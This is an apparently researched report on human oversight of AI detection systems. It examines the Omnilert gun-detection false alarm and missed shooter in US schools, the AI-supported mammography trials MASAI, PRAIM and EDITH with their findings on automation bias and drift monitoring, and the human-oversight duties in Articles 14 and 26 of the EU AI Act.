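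FRA promised to publish the railroads' monthly reports with its own analysis, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Supporters of the Secure Tracks Act, a bill in both houses of Congress, want to write the twice-weekly visual inspection into law.

Public attention has centred on Altoona, Pennsylvania, where Norfolk Southern trains derailed five times in 2026. About 65 cars left the track on 6 February, 17 on 7 March and 12 on 11 August, according to WPSU. The fourth derailment, on 23 October, prompted the local congressman, John Joyce, to demand explanations from the railroad and FRA, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Joyce wants answers on string of railroad mishaps* (2026). The fifth, on 1 December, involved five cars and was the county's 20th derailment on Norfolk Southern track since 2014, according to Kibler (2026), in *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona*.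 The earlier 15 averaged a little over one a year, so five in 2026 was unusually many.

The waiver took effect on this line on 2 August, after the first two derailments. Norfolk Southern reported a mechanical cause for one of these and a track problem for the other. According to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026), published a week after the fourth derailment, the company also said it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using sensors only in addition to them. If so, fewer inspections cannot explain the August and October derailments, and the cluster is not evidence against the waiver. Norfolk Southern's record there would not support further cuts either, because FRA's letter rules out using data from a railroad that kept its full visual schedule to show that reducing inspections is safe.

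## AI gun detection in American schools

Gun detection software in schools sends its findings to a reviewer, as the sensors that measure railway track do. Railway staff then measure each confirmed defect on site, but in schools the next step can be armed police confronting a student. Two incidents in 2025 involved Gun Detect, made by the Virginia company Omnilert. Near Baltimore, staff correctly cancelled a false alarm, but police still handcuffed a student. In Nashville, the software did not report the pistol of a student who killed a schoolmate.

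### From camera to police

Most schools already have cameras, but staff usually look at the recordings only after something has happened. Detection software searches the live video. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, Omnilert's program looks for people in each frame and examines the objects around them. If an object looks enough like a firearm to pass a set threshold, the program creates an alert with an enlarged image and a video clip. It does not identify faces, and it can find only guns that a camera can see. An executive of ZeroEyes, a competitor with customers in 46 states, says in FOX 2's *Metro Detroit schools implement AI gun detection system to better protect students* that the company's software would not detect a concealed weapon.

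A person then checks the image. ZeroEyes does this in its own operations centre. VOLT AI, a Maryland company whose software also looks for fights and medical emergencies, employs reviewers around the world who watch a few seconds of video before and after the flagged moment. Omnilert offers its own reviewers but also lets school staff check the images, as Igbonoba (2025) reports in *AI in School Security*.

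A vendor's reviewers can work day and night, and they get far more practice than one district's staff because they see images from many schools. Omnilert claims that its reviewers can verify an image in as little as three seconds. But a vendor's reviewers do not know the school. Robinson, a Texas district that uses VOLT AI, has received alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a prop sword from a theatre production and a rifle used in colour guard displays. School staff might recognize any of these immediately, or could send a colleague to look. However, a district that reviews its own alerts needs someone available whenever the cameras are running, including evenings and weekends.

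Baltimore County Public Schools allocated $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring and had its own school safety office review the alerts that Omnilert forwarded. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) summarizes an examination of the results by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects the software flagged. The safety office validated or cancelled each remaining alert and called the police only about those it validated. Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. So for every 10,000 objects the software flagged, the district received about 400 alerts and needed to tell the police about fewer than four.

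Lawyers suing the district describe this as a false-positive rate above 99 percent. That is an overstatement, because some alerts showed replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look, even though nobody needed to call the police.

### Kenwood High School, October 2025

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. The inspector general found that the gun detection software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand, which held something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. A company spokesperson said the lighting on the bag was also a cause.

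The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), except the dispatch time, which comes from the students' later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
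| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Officers with guns drawn ordered Allen to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him. The students allege that officers did the same to his three friends, according to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026).

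The reviewers had correctly cancelled the alert in about two minutes, and an automatic notice of the cancellation went to the 15 people who had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The district sent principals these messages only for awareness, but the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed its link to the video and enlarged the picture. The inspector general concluded that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation text. The principal told investigators that she noticed the text only after the police had cleared the school grounds.

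The students' lawyer says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the inspector general's account suggests that she did not know about it. The difference affects the remedy, because a rule that only the safety office may call the police will not reliably stop a principal who believes that a student has a gun and that nobody has acted.

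The report also lost information as it was passed along. The image went from the principal to the resource officer and then to the precinct, and patrol officers set off to find an armed person. The students say the responding officers had not seen the cancellation, although a police representative had helped make it. They also allege that the officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. County councilman Julian Jones, a former fire chief, told The Banner that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points." A precinct could remove one of them by phoning the safety office about any software alert. If officers set off while a dispatcher made the call, the check would not delay the response to a real emergency, and the officers could learn by radio if the alert was false.

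Sending alerts to fewer people would help too. Suppose each recipient has a 5 percent chance of missing a cancellation. With 15 recipients, the chance that at least one misses it is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54 percent.

With five recipients, the chance that at least one misses a cancellation is 23 percent. Few people who miss a cancellation will call the police, but a district that handles thousands of alerts will eventually have one who does.

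### What the district changed

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff open them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages so that everyone sees the same format. The office also recommended training twice a year for school executives and police. Officials had said principals received training in person before the system went live, but investigators could not verify this because the district provided no attendance records. WMAR-2 News also reports a warning that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

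The district accepted the recommendations. It said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025, and it told administrators to take any concerns directly to senior officials. The police department promised to remind resource officers of the procedure for alerts after school hours. The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group in Maryland, had called for an independent investigation and for less spending on surveillance.

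Most of these changes depend on people remembering a procedure when they think they are looking at a gun. It would be safer if cancelling an alert made its link open a picture with "cancelled" printed across it. According to the lawsuit, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot, which would have included that mark.

The inspector general found no evidence that the software was biased against Black students, on the grounds that it analyses moving objects and does not consider race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, who still believes that race played a part, asked whether the principal would have reported white students. Software that does not consider race could still produce more false alarms for some students than for others, because lighting and contrast could affect them differently. The district could check this by counting the students of each race in its thousands of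 stored alerts. That count would not show whether race influenced the principal's decision or the officers' conduct.

The four students sued the district, the police and Omnilert in November 2026, seeking damages and a court order to stop the district from using the system until it improves verification and training. No court has ruled on their claims. Omnilert apologized for what the students had gone through and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". It also noted that everyone who received the alert had received the cancellation, but receiving the cancellation did not guarantee that they read it.

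### Antioch High School, January 2025

Nine months before the Kenwood incident, on 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and wounded two other students before killing himself. Omnilert's software was running on some of the school's cameras but did not report his pistol.

The day after the shooting, a district spokesperson said the attacker had been too far from the cameras, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School*. Omnilert later gave a different explanation to WPLN News, a Nashville public radio station. It said the district had installed the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the only one of these in the cafeteria was pointing at another part of the room. The company also understood that the attacker had kept the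 gun hidden until he was in the cafeteria.

If the attacker was in the picture but too far away, the software was not good enough to detect the gun at that distance. If he was outside the picture, no software or guard watching that camera could have seen him. The camera's recording should show which explanation is right.

After the shooting, the software did detect the drawn weapons of arriving police officers on several cameras, including the one in the cafeteria. Omnilert cites this as proof that the system was fully functional. The detections show that the software had not silently stopped, as FirstEnergy's alarm program did in 2003. They are weaker evidence that it could have detected the attacker's pistol from where he stood, because the officers may have been closer to the cameras or holding larger weapons.

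In May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student who survived a gunshot wound to the arm, sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system. He claims that Omnilert did not adequately explain how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of a weapon limit detection. His lawyer also says Omnilert changed its website marketing after the shooting. The court has not decided the case. The district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and installed a system from another company, Evolv, in all its middle and high schools. Evolv's sensors stand at entrances and can detect weapons under clothing, which cameras cannot.

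### What a school can find out beforehand

A school can estimate from its floor plan where a camera will be too far away for gun detection. A common measure is pixels per foot, the number of image pixels that cover each foot of the scene. Suppose a camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and its lens covers a 90-degree angle, which makes its view twice as wide as the distance to the subject. At 48 feet the view is 96 feet wide, which gives 20 pixels per foot, so a 7-inch pistol held side-on covers about 12 pixels. At 96 feet the pistol covers only about six, so a large cafeteria may need several cameras.

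A calculation cannot replace a test on the school's own cameras. EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* describes a daylight test in which police officers held up weapons in front of a school district's cameras. One parking-lot camera produced no detections. The tester thought this understandable for an officer with a rifle at about 20 pixels per foot, but another officer had held up his weapon well within the advertised range. One camera's results from 2022 are weak evidence of the software's average performance today, but a buyer can use such results to decide which camera to investigate.

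There is little independent evidence on how many guns these systems miss. The inspector general's review covers what happened to alerts, so it helps in assessing false alarms but cannot reveal guns that the software never flagged. In their public statements about the two cases, neither the districts nor Omnilert cited an independent measurement of the share of guns the software misses. Security Sales & Integration's *Latest In* notes that Omnilert has a designation under the SAFETY Act, a US law that limits a seller's liability after a terrorist attack, but this legal status is not a measure of how many guns the software detects. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where a detection system identified six real firearms. This is a real benefit, but the figure does not show how many other guns passed the cameras unreported. Ken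 Trump, a school security consultant, told Igbonoba that the market is largely unregulated, and he advises districts to get a third-party assessment.

False alarms are easier to measure, but their rate depends on whether they are counted per camera, per school or per reviewer. The students' lawyer says Baltimore County has 12 false positives a day. If so, each of the district's 7,000 cameras produces one about every 19 months on average, each of its 165 schools has one about every two weeks, and the safety office has to judge a dozen a day. If those 12 are the 4 percent that Omnilert's monitoring let through, the software flags around 300 objects a day. A district should ask vendors for the number of alerts per camera, per school and per reviewer. The background section explains why nearly all alerts will be false when real guns are so rare.

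The most direct test of a gun detection system is a drill in which a police officer carries a replica gun past each camera, at several distances and in different light, while the building is empty. The drill shows which areas the software covers and how long an alert takes to reach the right people. Repeating it after anyone moves a camera or changes the software would catch new gaps.

Drills should also test cancellations. The safety office could send a test alert, cancel it, and ask every recipient ten minutes later whether the alert was still active. Such a drill might have revealed the problem with text messages at Kenwood before anyone got hurt. Because recipients could also miss a message that an alert is only a drill, the organizers should speak to the police dispatcher before they start and have someone at the dispatch desk throughout.

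Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has proposed unannounced audits for AI systems that analyse street cameras. *Who watches the AI watching your street?* (Zorz, 2026) describes his design, in which an independent body records what each operator says it needs the system's output for, and auditors later compare this with what the operator actually released. The audits are meant to catch people who misuse footage and would not reveal whether the software misses guns.

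Surprise checks would also work for accuracy. An outside auditor could choose a school camera at random, check that it is clean and points where the plan shows, and test it with a replica gun the same evening. The auditor could also pick a cancelled alert and trace who received it, when they opened the cancellation and whether anybody acted on the original alert. Checking a sample of the images that reviewers dismissed is less useful, because real guns are so rare that even a careless reviewer would usually not have dismissed any. Adding test images of guns to the reviewers' queue, as airports do with X-ray images of bags, would measure their attention much better.

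### One layer among several

School districts present gun detection as one of several safety measures. Baltimore County lists it alongside safety assistants, resource officers, secure entrance vestibules, a separate weapons detection system and staff training. Nashville's spokesperson listed similar measures after the Antioch shooting and said there was "no foolproof solution". Councilman Jones said that Baltimore County's schools and police had shown him examples in which Omnilert's information helped prevent harm, though their joint statement gives no details.

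The best argument for the software is that it replaces nobody on most school cameras. Few schools had anyone watching live, so little human skill is lost in the handover. David Wrzesinski, the safety director in Robinson, points out that a person paid $30,000 a year to watch screens could not concentrate as consistently as software, and research on vigilance supports him. The same money would cover 60 cameras at Omnilert's list price of $500 a year each. However, the district also has to handle a new stream of alarms, some of which may reach armed officers.

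Adding layers of detection reduces the chance of missing a gun only if the layers have different blind spots. Entrance sensors and cameras complement each other because sensors can find hidden weapons and cameras can find visible ones. To prevent false alarms, each layer of review must be able to stop an alert for good. Baltimore County had two sets of reviewers between the software and the police. The second set stopped the alert, but the principal bypassed that review by contacting the resource officer herself.

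## AI reading of screening mammograms

A screening mammogram is an X-ray of the breasts, taken to find cancer in women who have no symptoms. In most European programmes, two specialists examine each one. Software that reads mammograms therefore takes over skilled work, whereas gun detection software monitors school cameras that nobody was watching. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer, so readers look through many normal images for signs that are rare and sometimes faint.

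### Double reading and how AI can take over part of it

European guidelines recommend double reading, but a shortage of breast radiologists makes it hard to sustain in several countries, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. In Germany, two radiologists read each examination independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, the programme recalls the woman for further tests.

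Double reading still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016, when screening detected about 70 percent of cancers. Any AI system should be compared with that detection rate.

Software can replace the second reader. The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tested this on about 55,600 women by having two radiologists and an AI system read every examination. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI with one radiologist found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists (95 percent confidence interval 0 to 9 percent) and recalled slightly fewer women. But the number of recalls depends heavily on how disagreements between the AI and the radiologist are resolved. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found changes in recalls ranging from a modest fall to a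 90 percent rise. The largest rises came from studies that counted an examination as positive if either reader flagged it.

Software can also sort examinations by risk, so that one radiologist reads most of them and two read the most suspicious. MASAI, the Swedish trial described below, tested this arrangement.

The most radical option is to clear the lowest-risk examinations without a radiologist reading them. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* estimated the effect using 99,489 past examinations from Norway. Clearing every examination with an AI score of 1 to 5 out of 10 would have cut the number radiologists read by 55 percent, but missed 15 of the 688 cancers that screening had found, or 2.2 percent. Raising the limit to 7 would have cut the number by 71 percent and missed 21 cancers. These figures leave out any extra cancers radiologists might find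 with the time saved, and any cancers that both the AI and the original readers missed.

### The MASAI trial

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the trial's early results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and 172 declined to take part. A computer randomly assigned the others to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The analysis covered 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group.

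The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The system labelled about the top 1 percent as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to switch on the AI's marks on the image only after their own reading. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read, so the same 16 radiologists read examinations from both groups.

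| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers per woman (95 percent confidence interval 9 to 51 percent) and required 44 percent fewer readings. The number of false positives was practically the same.

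Detecting more cancers can lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that grow so slowly they would never have harmed the woman. These cancers are then treated needlessly. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning that they had spread into surrounding tissue. The other 23 were in situ, or confined to where they began. Each group had three low-grade cancers of the main in situ type, which are the most likely to be harmless. This is reassuring, although the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, which rose from 67 to 100.

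MASAI tested the AI's risk scores and marks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the gain. It also used only one version of the AI and one manufacturer's X-ray machines.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

A missed cancer goes unnoticed at first because the woman receives a normal result. If she later develops symptoms, it may be diagnosed as an interval cancer, one found after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round. Some interval cancers grew after the mammogram, and no reader could have seen them. Randomization should give both groups in a trial about the same number of these, so a difference in interval cancers between the groups reflects what the readers missed. Interval cancers also provide an independent check, since the diagnosis usually starts with symptoms and does not depend on the AI or the radiologist who cleared the image.

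A detection count cannot do this. A system could find many slow-growing cancers while overlooking fast-growing ones, and its detection rate would still rise.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final MASAI results in January 2026. Over two years, there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI-supported reading if its rate was no more than 20 percent higher than that of double reading. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading narrowly met the criterion because the upper end of that interval was just below 1.20.

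The trial shows that removing nearly half of the readings is unlikely to have raised interval cancers by more than about a fifth. It does not establish the "fewer missed cancer cases" announced in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, because chance could easily explain a difference of 11 cancers (p = 0.41). The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 against 48) or of aggressive types (43 against 59), but chance could explain these differences too.

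Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening finds, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. The calculation for the AI group is

338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5 percent.

Most of the rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening rather than the 11 fewer interval cancers. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the AI group would have had only about 33 fewer interval cancers, so more than half of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. The next screening would have found some of these, though finding them earlier may still help the woman. Others might never have caused harm. Comparing how many cancers the next round finds in each group would help to distinguish these possibilities.

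### PRAIM in Germany

The German PRAIM study was more than four times as large but gives weaker evidence, because it did not assign women to groups at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could choose for each examination whether to use software that showed the AI's findings. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one of them used it.

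The AI tagged about 57 percent of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5 percent, it provided a "safety net". If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software displayed an alert that showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

Some radiologists used the AI software to read the examinations it had tagged normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. The usual program had better zoom controls and made it easier to share annotations at the consensus conference. The switching moved women with a higher chance of cancer into the control group. The researchers changed their analysis plan to give the most weight to comparisons where a similar examination could have ended up in either group.

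After this adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 percent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 percent). Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the size of the benefit depends considerably on the adjustment. A check for remaining bias found none, but only randomization protects against unmeasured differences. Recall rates were nearly equal with and without AI.

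The benefit of finding the extra cancers was also less clear than in MASAI. In situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. The 2025 paper left the analysis of interval cancers to a follow-up after two to three years.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated the effect of leaving the examinations tagged normal unread. Readings would have fallen by 57 percent and recalls by 15 percent, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent above the control group's. Of the 1,679 cancers found in the AI group, 20 would have been missed because they were in examinations tagged normal. Like the Norwegian estimate, the calculation cannot include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

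### National decisions and the British trial

Many Swedish regions have begun using AI-supported reading, according to Lund University. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, said the hurdle to adopting it is low because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. That covers installation, but a region also needs a way to notice if the software gets worse.

Denmark has also reported good results. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent, and the reading workload fell by a third. These figures compare periods before and after AI was introduced, so other changes may have contributed. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a European expert panel supports reading with AI but notes that MASAI's fall in interval cancers was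 not statistically significant.

Britain plans to run its own trial first, called EDITH, which aims to enrol 660,000 women at about 30 centres (ISRCTN, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, 2025). The trial randomly assigns each clinic day to double reading, to AI in place of the second reader, or to AI sorting as in MASAI. To count as better, AI must find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women. The limit on extra recalls is two per 1,000.

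Recruitment for the EDITH trial began in Cambridge in November 2026, six months later than planned, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. At least one specialist will see every scan, so the trial will not test letting AI clear scans that no specialist has read. Britain screens women every three years, which gives missed cancers longer to appear between screenings but also delays the results. Recruitment is due to last three years, so full interval-cancer results are unlikely before 2032.

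### What a wrong suggestion does to the reader

Once software has replaced the second reader, the remaining radiologist is the main protection against its mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how well 27 radiologists caught such mistakes. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks, with a suggested rating from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers made the suggestions correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

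AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of images that radiologists rated correctly:

| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious an image was.

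The experiment probably overestimates the danger in a clinic. No patient depended on the answers, and a wrong BI-RADS category does not always lead to a wrong decision about recall. The radiologists also saw the suggestion while forming their judgement, whereas in PRAIM the safety net appeared only after the radiologist had decided, so the alert could not influence the first judgement.

A missing AI warning can also mislead readers. In a study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and published in July 2026, readers' median sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points when the AI failed to flag a cancer. They also looked directly at the cancer less often, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Participants in the 1993 gauge experiment similarly missed malfunctions when the "OK" light stayed on.

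In MASAI, the single reader of a low-risk examination could see the low score before looking at the image. The researchers intended the scores to make readers more cautious about recalling low-risk women and more alert to cancer in high-risk ones. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting can shift a radiologist's threshold without the radiologist noticing. If the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low score, the radiologist who should catch the error has already been led not to expect cancer. Hiding low scores until the radiologist has recorded a decision would keep the reading independent but add some false positives.

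In PRAIM, radiologists in the AI group found one cancer in every 7,700 examinations tagged normal, while those in the control group found one in every 4,300. This may be a sign that the tag made radiologists less careful, but the evidence is inconclusive because the rates rest on only 45 cancers, the groups differed, and the AI group recalled slightly more of the women whose examinations were tagged normal.

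### Do doctors lose skill?

Bainbridge predicted that people would lose skills they stopped practising. The most discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI detection at the end of 2021. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

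Critics object that patients were not randomly assigned, either to the two periods or to colonoscopy with or without AI. If doctors used the AI for patients they thought more likely to have adenomas, the unaided group would have had fewer to find. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors miss more. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies to lose a skill.

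The results with AI switched on strengthen the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of those 734 colonoscopies, also below the earlier 28.4 percent. After the AI arrived, the combined rate for both groups was 24 percent. The way doctors divided patients between the groups cannot explain a fall in the combined rate, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could. Deskilling could too, if it was large enough to outweigh the help from the AI. The study is a good reason to measure doctors' unaided skill, but weak evidence of how much of it they lose.

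The MASAI trial allows a rough check for loss of skill in reading mammograms without AI, because its radiologists kept reading the control group's examinations unaided. They found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 in the first 80,033 women of the trial, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, and 5.0 per 1,000 over the whole trial. These rates give no sign of a large loss, but the radiologists practised unaided throughout, unlike readers in an ordinary AI-supported service. Such a service could keep a random share of sessions free of AI and compare each reader's results over the years.

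### How a reader overrules the AI

Radiologists often overruled the AI in both studies. In MASAI, they were instructed to recall women with extra-high-risk examinations unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9 percent and dismissed the flags for about 400 women. In PRAIM, they saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and rejected just over half. The 1,077 they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

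Dismissing flags keeps false positives down, but nobody yet knows how many of the dismissed flags were correct. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice as the opposite of automation bias. A service can find out which of these errors its readers make by following up the women whose flags they dismissed. In EDITH, a reader cannot dismiss an examination with a very high AI score on their own, because it always goes to arbitration, where further experts decide.

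Overruling a low score is just as important. In PRAIM, radiologists sent 8,032 examinations tagged normal to the consensus conference, recalled 1,905 of the women and found the 20 cancers mentioned above. If software cleared these examinations unread, nobody could overrule it. The remaining safeguard would be the symptoms women report, which led to 169 of the 1,110 recalls in MASAI's AI group. A service that clears images unread would therefore need to send any woman who mentions a lump to a radiologist, whatever her score.

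### Watching the AI after adoption

Software and X-ray machines change after a trial ends. PRAIM's software went through ten updates even during the study, three of which changed the AI models. A screening service needs to notice when performance drifts, but the most meaningful measures take the longest to collect.

The table applies the rates from MASAI's AI group to a hypothetical service that screens 1,000 women a week. It shows roughly how long the service would have to collect data for an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-quarter change in a rate, with a 5 percent risk of a false warning.

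| Measure | Expected from a week's screening | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations scoring 10 | 72 | 2 weeks |
| Women recalled | 21 | 6 weeks |
| Cancers found at screening | 6 | 4 months, plus time to confirm diagnoses |
| Interval cancers | 1–2 | 20 months of screening, plus 2 years of waiting |

The share of examinations at each score is the best early warning. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give about a tenth of examinations a score of 10, but in MASAI only 7.2 percent received one. A service monitoring the scores would have suspected a mismatch within weeks. But staff can learn from the share only that something has changed, and it could stay steady even if the system gave high scores to the wrong women.

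The recall rate depends on both the AI's behaviour and the radiologists' response to it. If the AI begins flagging harmless shadows, careful radiologists may dismiss them, which keeps recalls level but adds to their work. The detection rate more directly measures how well screening achieves its purpose, but it also depends on the women's ages and on how many are attending for the first time.

England's national programme screens about 2.1 million women a year, so in less than half a week it would collect as much data as the small service does in four months. But a national average can hide a fault at one site, as it did with Optus's emergency calls, so programmes should compare results by site, X-ray machine and software version.

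Before installing an update, a service can run the old and new versions on the same stored mammograms, including several hundred with confirmed cancers, and see the same day which cancers the new version would miss. This test can't show how a new X-ray machine will affect the AI, because the stored images came from the old one. After changing machines, the service could return to double reading at that site until the scores and recalls stabilise. EDITH will compare AI systems on images from each make of machine, which should help services choose a machine and an AI system that work well together.

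Auditing a random sample of cleared images finds very few missed cancers. In the Norwegian estimate, the 55,150 cleared examinations contained 15 known cancers. If radiologists read a random 5 percent, about 2,760 examinations, they could expect to see fewer than one of those cancers. If the AI began missing twice as many, they would still expect to see only one or two. A better audit starts with cancers found later. When a woman develops an interval cancer or has one found at her next screening, staff look up the AI's earlier score and have a radiologist re-examine the earlier image, mixed with normal ones so that hindsight does not bias the reading.

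Easily detected software failures should automatically lead to human reading. In MASAI, all 342 examinations that the software failed to process went to standard double reading. EDITH will record failure rates and aims to develop a monitoring method for national use. A programme could adopt limits that restore double reading when results worsen, as the American track waiver restores the second weekly inspection. This would work only if the programme still employed enough radiologists, so one that had used all of the saved reading time to cut posts could not return to double reading.

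## Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The Swedish and German screening programmes chose for themselves how radiologists should check the AI, but human oversight will soon be a legal duty for many AI systems in the European Union. The EU's 2024 AI Act sets stricter rules for AI that can do more harm, and Article 14 requires human oversight of every system the Act classes as "high-risk". That class covers AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices. It also covers the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure.

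### What the overseer must be able to do

Makers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording, which lists five things that overseers must be able to do:

- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour.
- Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output (automation bias).
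- Interpret the output correctly.
- Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver would do badly on the monitoring requirement because it marked a switch to estimated positions with two small letters. The Kenwood High School case would do badly on the override requirement because the principal acted on a gun alert that others had already cancelled.

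Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Article 14 sets no detection rate, response time or limit on false alarms. The maker must make oversight possible, but the five points in Article 14(4) do not require anyone to show that overseers actually catch errors. A regulator who wanted such proof would have to rely on the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system.

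The duty concerning automation bias is the hardest to enforce. A maker could put a warning in the manual, but instructions alone do not prevent the bias. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced the system's failures during training became less biased, so training that includes real failures is a better way to meet this duty than a warning.

Explanations of the output can also mislead. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for described patients, some with a recommendation from a program. When the recommendation was wrong and came with an easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. A maker who adds such explanations to help people interpret the output should therefore also test them on wrong outputs.

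### How the Act divides the duties

The Act calls the maker of a system the provider and the organization that uses it the deployer. Before selling a system, the provider must identify the measures needed to oversee it. The provider can build these measures into the system where technically feasible, leave them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar where the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg concluded that the main responsibility lies with the provider, because the Act contains few details about technical design.

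Article 26 covers the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* page includes these duties:

- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Follow the maker's instructions and monitor how the system works.
- Suspend the system, and inform the maker and the authorities, if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
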